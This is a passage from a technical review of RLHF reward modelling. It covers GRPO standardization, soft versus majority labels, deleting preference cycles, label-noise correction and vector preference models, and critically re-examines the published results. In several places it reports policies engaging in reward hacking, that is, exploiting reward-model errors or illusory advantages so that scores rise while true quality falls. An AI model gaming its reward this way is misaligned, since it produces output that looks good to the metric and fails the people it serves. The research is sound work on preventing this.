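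The sixth model had a reward variance of 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but their accuracy on the policy's own responses was only 59% to 66%. Training against the sixth model raised the true reward more slowly than training against the less accurate models. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. The second correlation is negative largely because of the sixth model, which was deliberately flattened, and both are imprecise because they come from only a handful of reward models.

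High variance in a reward model's scores makes learning faster whether or not the scores are right. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs than in shorter ones. Under inaccurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors. Policies trained with accurate models also reached a given true reward with less movement away from the initial policy.

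When a reward model is fitted to conflicting labels, the policy gradient is equally small whether the dissenting labels were mistakes or reflect real disagreement. The policy therefore learns slowly, which wastes training time if the labels were mistakes but is appropriate if people disagree.

### Standardizing rewards within a group

Many current pipelines avoid small gradients by rescaling rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each:

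advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant multiplies the standard deviation by the same constant, so the advantages do not change. Standardization therefore undoes any uniform shrinkage separately for each prompt.

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference between a clear preference and a near-tie. Suppose a group contains one sample each of A, C and B. With the accidental scores of 0.13, 0 and −0.13 from the Condorcet trio, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 5, 0 and −5, which would represent overwhelming agreement, give the same advantages. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other −1, however close the scores are. Soft labels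 reduce margins on prompts that divide people, but GRPO's normalization undoes that reduction before the policy is updated.

The KL penalty also becomes weaker on near-ties. Dividing a prompt's rewards by a standard deviation s is equivalent to multiplying β by s for that prompt. The accidental scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11 when A, B and C are equally common, so a coefficient of 0.04 initially acts like one of 0.004. s changes as the policy changes, and the final policy does not follow the exponential formula. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the policies GRPO settles on and confirms that they differ from that formula. It concludes that at the default coefficient of 0.04 in TRL, a popular training library, the result may mostly reflect the reward rather than the reference model.

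In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the danger of standardization with a model in which each reward is the response's true value plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt. On one prompt, the true values have a standard deviation of 2, so noise accounts for 1% of the variance in rewards. On another, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.05, so noise accounts for 94%. Without standardization, the advantages on the second prompt are about a tenth as large as on the first. With it, they are equally large, so the mostly random differences in reward on the second prompt affect the policy as much as the mostly real differences on the first.

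To test this, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, using a Bradley–Terry-style reward model and eight responses per prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, removing the division by the standard deviation raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the win rate on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlapped slightly. On math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the noise explanation predicts.

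Standardization explains only a small part of the loss of variety in these runs. The original model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of diversity. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 2.08, and GRPO without the division reduced it to 2.28. Li and colleagues did not measure annotator disagreement, so it is unknown how much of the noise came from conflicting labels.

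*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation. When a reward model gives nearly identical scores to a group of images, dividing the differences between scores by their tiny standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences into what the paper calls an "illusory advantage", which the policy learns to exploit.

The results from Razin and colleagues support enlarging small reward differences, while those from Li and colleagues support leaving them small. Both can be right, because the first study shrank the reward differences in a correct ranking and the second used a noisy reward model. A compromise would be to divide every reward by a single standard deviation calculated over the whole dataset. This would undo uniform shrinkage but keep margins smaller on prompts where labelers disagree than on prompts where they agree.

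### Soft and majority labels in a trained policy

The calculations suggest that two reward models with similar rankings but different margins should perform alike in best-of-n and differently in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their paper is mainly about rewards with a variance, but its baselines include two Bradley–Terry models that differ only in whether they were trained on soft or majority labels.

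The researchers trained these models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer3, which also contains several people's votes on each pair. They counted a tie as half a vote for each response and discarded pairs with an even split, so neither model learned from the cases where the two kinds of label would differ most.

The soft-label models had smaller margins, as the split-vote formula predicts. The table compares the models' accuracy on two benchmarks and their Brier scores on the second. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. Each cell gives the soft-label result first, then the majority-label result.

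| Model size | Training data | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MultiPref | 44.7% / 58.6% | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| 1B | HelpSteer2 | 72.2% / 73.5% | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| 1B | HelpSteer3 | 69.1% / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| 1B | PersonalLLM | 71.3% / 68.6% | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.262 / 0.310 |
| 3B | MultiPref | 71.7% / 75.9% | 59.3% / 57.1% | 0.236 / 0.295 |
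| 3B | HelpSteer3 | 79.4% / 77.7% | 60.9% / 60.3% | 0.267 / 0.285 |
| 8B | MultiPref | 72.6% / 69.0% | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| 8B | HelpSteer2 | 87.1% / 85.1% | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.248 / 0.235 |

Neither soft nor majority labels consistently produce more accurate reward models. Soft-label models are more accurate on RewardBench in five of the eight rows, but the largest gap, in the first row, involves a soft-label model that performed worse than guessing. Soft labels have a clearer advantage in calibration. On PPE-P, six of the eight majority-label models have a worse Brier score than a constant prediction of 50%, compared with three of the soft-label models. The exception is HelpSteer2, where calibration is the same at 1 billion parameters and better with majority labels at 8 billion.

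Fang and colleagues then used the 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to optimize Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. For PPO, they trained the policy on 20,000 samples with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and tested it on the same 500 prompts. UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, scored the results in place of human judges.

In best-of-n, the soft-label and majority-label models performed similarly. Under PPO, the policy trained with majority labels degraded quickly, but the one trained with soft labels did not. Fang and colleagues attribute the rapid decline to reward hacking. The results appear as curves without printed values, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

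The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment does not establish that majority labels taught the model worse preferences. Wider margins weaken the KL penalty when β stays the same. In the earlier example with three votes per pair, majority labels widened the best margin from 1.10 to 1.69, so a β of 0.02 would restrain the policy only as much as 0.013 does with soft labels. The majority-label policy may simply have moved further from its starting point in the same number of steps, in which case a larger β would have helped. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model would separate the two explanations.

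The results for the mean-and-variance model without anchor labels support the same conclusion. It also did about as well as the others in best-of-n and degraded quickly under PPO, although it did not learn from majority labels. Pairwise votes do not fix the scale of its average rewards, so a penalty of 0.02 may not suit it.

The anchored versions remained stable under PPO and did best in best-of-n, where anchors from a Skywork reward model gave the strongest result, although the earlier doubt about borrowed judgement applies here too. In best-of-n, Fang and colleagues also tried replacing each response's average reward with a low quantile of its predicted distribution, which penalizes uncertain responses. If the score is the mean minus one standard deviation, for example, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0 and ranks below one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard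 deviation of 0.5, which scores 1. Responses selected using lower quantiles scored higher under UltraRM-13b.

All these comparisons are limited by their judge, UltraRM-13b, which also gives each response a single number. If it had learned the same scores, it would rate a policy highly for producing A in the 90/60/60 cycle. The policy was also small, and all the reward models in the PPO runs were trained on one dataset, with 50:50 pairs removed.

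## Whether removing or modelling cycles improves the policy

If cycles and contradictory labels make policies worse, then removing them, or giving the reward model a way to represent them, should make policies better. Several teams have trained policies after making one of these changes. Their results can show whether the conflicting labels were harmful only if the teams changed nothing else.

### What a fair test needs

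Removing cycles usually changes much else about the training data. Deleting conflicting labels shrinks the dataset, so a fair comparison must train the repaired and unrepaired models on the same number of labels. The filter also removes close calls, because chance cycles are most common among responses of similar quality. A proper control would therefore delete the same number of labels at random from pairs that are about equally close. If this helped just as much, the improvement would not be due to removing cycles.

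The comparison should also control for answer length, because judges tend to favor longer answers and some training methods lengthen them. The final judge should be a person, or a model that has not learned the same preferences as the reward model. The policies should be equally far from the reference model, which the soft-label experiment in the previous section did not check. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

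### Deleting cycles from a judge's verdicts

*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses and a language model judge compares every pair. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie produces no arrow. A group contains a conflict if following the arrows can lead from a response back to itself. The method deletes the smallest set of arrows that removes every such loop, using exhaustive search for groups of up to ten responses. It then scores each response by its remaining wins minus losses, and GRPO standardizes those scores as usual.

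The experiment does not train a Bradley–Terry reward model. The closest baseline uses Elo ratings, which are updated after each comparison. Like Bradley–Terry, Elo predicts the result of a comparison from a logistic function of the difference between the two responses' ratings. A simpler baseline rewards each response with its win rate in the group, which ranks the responses in the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit when every pair has one verdict.

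Deleting labels to break cycles can recover information that win rates lose. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so win rates leave two ties. Deleting the label for D over A breaks every cycle, and wins minus losses are then 2, 1, −1 and −2. The resulting order A, B, C, D agrees with five of the six original labels.

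When three responses form a preference cycle, each has a win rate of one half, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Deleting one verdict to break the cycle picks a winner arbitrarily, and GRPO's standardization then gives that choice as much influence on the policy as a unanimous ranking would have.

Liu and colleagues measured how often judges produce conflicts on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one good response and three worse ones. Judges produced conflicts on 4.9% of prompts on average and 6.7% at most. A judge that chose at random between every pair would produce a conflict on 62.5% of such prompts. Rates may be higher during training, when all the responses come from one policy and are closer in quality.

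They then trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 real user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and tested the policies on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so the final judge was at least a different model from the one that supplied the rewards. They repeated the experiment with four wordings of the judge's instructions:

| Judge's instructions | Judge accuracy | Prompts with a conflict | Arena-Hard, win rates | Arena-Hard, cycles deleted |
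|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.4 | 52.0 |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.7 |

Elo ratings scored within 0.4 points of win rates under each wording. Deleting cycles beat both every time, by 0.6 to 1.5 points over win rates. But the gain was the same 0.6 points at the highest and lowest conflict rates, whereas it should grow with the number of cycles if cycles were lowering the scores. The scores are also noisy. Each is the peak over all training steps in two runs, and changing the instructions alone moved the baseline by 1.4 points. With the smaller Qwen3-8B and a related training algorithm, the gain on Arena-Hard was 0.5 points, and the WritingBench score fell from 8.37 to 8.32.

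Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the random-deletion control. Using instructions P5, they broke the cycles in three ways. Deleting arrows at random until no cycle remained gave 51.6, reversing arrows gave 51.0, and the smallest deletion gave 52.7, compared with 51.2 for plain win rates. All three methods remove every cycle, but only the smallest deletion helped much, so the benefit seems to depend on which verdicts are removed. The smallest deletion tends to remove verdicts that several others contradict, like D over A in the example, and these are more likely to be mistakes.

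This comparison is weaker because the scores for the smallest deletion are identical in every category to those in the paper's main results, which supposedly used different judge instructions (P1). If both tables report the same run, one of them compares policies trained under different instructions.

### Correcting labels without deleting them

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, kept every label and corrected the loss for estimated label errors. Their labels are yes-or-no judgements of single responses, so they contain no preference pairs or cycles. A second network estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, partly from trusted labels that make up 5% of the training data.

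The correction works like reversing the flip formula from earlier. If good and bad labels both flip 20% of the time, a response labelled good contributes 4/3 of the loss for "good" minus 1/3 of the loss for "bad". Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. When Pan and colleagues tried a single error rate for the whole dataset, the share of variance that the reward model explained on HelpSteer dropped from 34% to 10%. This fits the earlier point that uneven error rates do more harm than uniform ones.

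They then trained policies with GRPO against reward models fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which they had deliberately flipped some labels. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, correcting the loss raised the safety score from 0.67 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.52 to 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest rival method, which also had the trusted labels that the uncorrected model lacked, reached 0.75 and 0.67. These are the clearest policy gains from any repair here, and they show that label errors can harm a policy when there are known correct labels to recover. The policy tests measured only safety, not whether the safer policies remained helpful.

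Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, kept the Bradley–Terry loss but changed how the network computes the score. Their reward is a weighted sum of non-negative factors, with the same weights for all responses. The training objective pushes most factors and weights towards zero, which should stop the model from relying on incidental features. The reward is still one number per response, so it cannot represent a cycle.

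With 40% label noise, the model beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by as much as 16.7% in accuracy, but that test measured only the reward model. For the policy experiments, Duan and colleagues trained on a cleaner dataset without adding noise, so the policy gains are weak evidence about how the method handles conflicting labels.

The gains are also smaller than reported. Duan and colleagues report average benchmark scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of 62.8 before PPO and 75.0 after, but the eight scores before PPO average 67.5. For their second policy, the correct averages are 62.1 and 62.3, a gain of 0.2 points instead of the reported 6.6. Nearly all of the first policy's improvement comes from two question-answering tests, one of which rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that much trivia, so the improvement more likely comes from a change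 in how it formats answers.

Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote each answer. On average they preferred the trained policy in 51% of pairs and the untrained one in 31%. This is the only human evaluation of a repaired policy among these studies, but the experts did not compare that policy with one trained on ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, so the result does not show whether the repair helped.

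### Judge error or real disagreement

The main objection to deleting cycles is that some of them are real. Deleting a link of the Condorcet trio discards a preference held by two thirds of people and chooses a winner that the remaining votes don't justify. In the 90/60/60 cycle, a method that only counts deleted links treats the 90% preference for A over B as no more important than the other two. A method that kept the strongest link would still have to choose between the orders C, A, B and A, B, C, with no basis for the choice because the other two majorities are both 60%.

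Correcting labels runs the same risk. Pan and colleagues illustrate label noise with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They treat the practical reply as the true preference and votes for the empathetic one as noise. But they also write that neither criterion is universally dominant, so it is hard to see why those votes are errors. The simulated flips in their experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the original labels.

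A good defense of *Taming the Judge* is that many cycles come from one AI judge and involve no disagreement between people. Each RewardBench 2 prompt has an agreed best response, so any cycle that includes that response must contain at least one wrong verdict, which can be deleted without discarding anyone's opinion.

Cycles nevertheless expose only a small share of a judge's mistakes. With the P2 instructions, the judge failed to pick the best response in 14.3% of comparisons. If those failures were independent wrong choices, at least 24% of prompts would contain a cycle, but only 6.7% did. For P4, the corresponding figures are 36% and 2.3%. Many of the failures must therefore be ties, which create no arrows, or mistakes that fit a consistent ranking, which removing cycles cannot correct. For example, the judge may place the best response last in all three comparisons.

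Ties may also explain why accuracy and the conflict rate rose together across the four sets of instructions, with a correlation of 0.98. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a dilemma in which more accurate judging brings more contradictions. But a tie counts as a failure in their accuracy measure and cannot contribute to a loop, so instructions that produce more ties will lower both numbers even if the judge's underlying preferences stay the same. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that the cycles reflect anything worth keeping.

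Repeating the comparisons would help decide which cycles to delete. A cycle that disappears when the same judge sees the pairs again probably arose by chance. One that returns could reflect a stable bias or a trade-off between qualities, as with the annotator who weighs accuracy against brevity. For pooled human labels, the developer would also need to know who gave each label. Without that information, deleting cycles is much easier to defend for a single AI judge than for a group of people.

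### Giving each response a vector

A developer who thinks the cycles are real can try to represent them. In the General Preference Model, Zhang and colleagues give each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, and the predicted log-odds that A beats B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, a property called antisymmetry, so the two predicted probabilities always add up to one. For longer vectors, the score is the sum of the same product over several pairs of coordinates.

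The formula compares directions. If both vectors have length 1, s(A, B) is the sine of the angle from A to B. Place three responses evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The vectors for A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. The model also learns a multiplier for each prompt. A multiplier of 0.8 reduces the log-odds to 0.69, which matches the two-thirds majorities of the Condorcet trio. If the second coordinate is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

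Training the policy still requires one number per response. Zhang and colleagues sample several responses from the current policy and average each one's predicted result against the others. They train with both Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which averages the predicted win probabilities, and their own method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which averages the log-odds. If the policy produces the Condorcet trio in equal shares, all three get the same average, just as they would get equal Bradley–Terry scores. The vectors make a difference once the shares are unequal, because the response that usually beats the most common one gets the highest average.

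Over many rounds, averaging win probabilities leads towards the maximal lottery from the previous section. Averaging log-odds leads towards a similar mixture that gives strong preferences more weight, so C's share in the 90/60/60 cycle rises from 67% to 73%. The proof for GPO covers the average of the policies from all rounds, but the experiments ran for three rounds and tested each round's policy separately.

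Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and compared its answers with GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-turbo also acting as the judge. The table gives the results after the third round, with the Bradley–Terry result first in each pair:

| Preference model and training method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Extra length of answers with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
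| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 65% |

The vector model has a higher raw win rate than the Bradley–Terry model in all four comparisons, but a lower one in all four once the benchmark adjusts for length. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the raw rates when they conclude that their model improves alignment. The adjusted rates suggest that the policy mostly learned to write longer responses. On the adjusted rates, each model led in two settings after the first round, but Bradley–Terry led in all four from the second round on.

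At 2 billion parameters, the vector model predicted preferences better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, averaging 82.3% accuracy against 74.9%. Its ability to model cycles probably doesn't explain the gap, because RewardBench consists of separate pairs with agreed winners. The Bradley–Terry baseline may also have been weak.

### Combining a score with a vector

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same kinds of model again on a similar dataset. Their 2-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 79.8% on RewardBench, and their best vector model of that size scored 81.0%. The vector models' advantage fell from 7.4 points to 1.2.

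One objection to the General Preference Model is that, with two coordinates, it cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, such as one correct answer competing with three flawed ones. A response beats only those whose vectors lie within the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle cannot all fit in one half-circle. Four coordinates are enough, since one pair can represent the cycle while the other makes the best response beat every member of it.

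Huang and colleagues go further and claim that, for any number of coordinates, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member. Their proof doesn't establish this. It repeats the same circle in every pair of coordinates and shows that no vector beats every point on it, but the model can arrange the vectors differently. The paper's own four-coordinate construction represents the same cycle together with a response that beats all its members. The objection is sound for the two-coordinate model, but Zhang and colleagues tested up to eight coordinates.

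The proposed Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the vector product:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + s(A, B).

A response with a high enough score now beats every response in a cycle, because the vector part is bounded. In principle, the score represents the ranking and the vectors represent only cycles, as in the split into scores and a cyclic remainder described earlier. This requires the vectors to average zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector part also represented some of the ranking.

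On RewardBench 2, the hybrid model's best average score was 57.6% at 2 billion parameters, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. At 8 billion, it was 71.0% against 70.1%. Huang and colleagues take the hybrid's lead on the Ties section at 8 billion (74.5% against 73.5%) as confirmation that the design handles complex preferences. However, the spacing of the reported scores suggests that the section has about 102 prompts, in which case the lead amounts to one prompt.

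For the policy, they used SPPO and a variant that changes the balance between the two parts from round to round. This table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after three rounds. In each cell, the first figure comes from a 2-billion-parameter preference model and the second from one with 8 billion:

| Preference model and training method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
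|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% / 40.6% | 40.9% / 43.7% | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| Vectors, SPPO | 40.3% / 41.1% | 42.1% / 41.2% | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% / 40.6% | 43.6% / 44.6% | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| Hybrid, changing balance | 44.8% / 41.9% | 46.8% / 44.7% | 8.24 / 7.86 |

Vectors no longer do worse than Bradley–Terry after the length adjustment, though they do worse on MT-Bench. The hybrid model gains 2.9 points on AlpacaEval under plain SPPO with the small preference model, but the gain disappears with the larger one (40.62% against 40.56%). If Bradley–Terry were failing because human preferences contain cycles, a larger scalar model should fail in the same way. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that the extra outputs help a small network learn ordinary preferences.

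The version with the changing balance did best on AlpacaEval, but it makes little use of the cyclic part. In round t, it multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t, so the vector part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. Even without vectors, the first round gave a higher length-controlled win rate than the full hybrid model, at 40.3% against 39.7% with the small preference model and 39.8% against 38.6% with the large one. On Arena-Hard, however, leaving out the vectors lowered the result with the small preference model from 39.3% to 36.7%.

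Huang and colleagues also tried the reverse schedule with the larger preference model, starting with only the vector part and adding the score later. The final AlpacaEval result fell to 38.7%, below plain Bradley–Terry. They conclude that a policy should learn the general ranking first and the cyclic preferences afterwards. But the score-first schedule also doubles the score margins in the first round and multiplies them by about 1.6 in the third, which would strengthen the training signal even in a model without vectors. They did not apply the same multipliers to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so the gain could come from wider margins alone.

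The evaluation was more careful than in most of these studies. A human annotator agreed with the GPT-4o-mini judge on 88% of 500 answer pairs, and two other GPT models ranked the main methods in the same order. With Gemma-2-9B as the policy, the scheduled hybrid reached 52.2% on AlpacaEval against 48.8% for Bradley–Terry, but the two again differed in both preference model and schedule.
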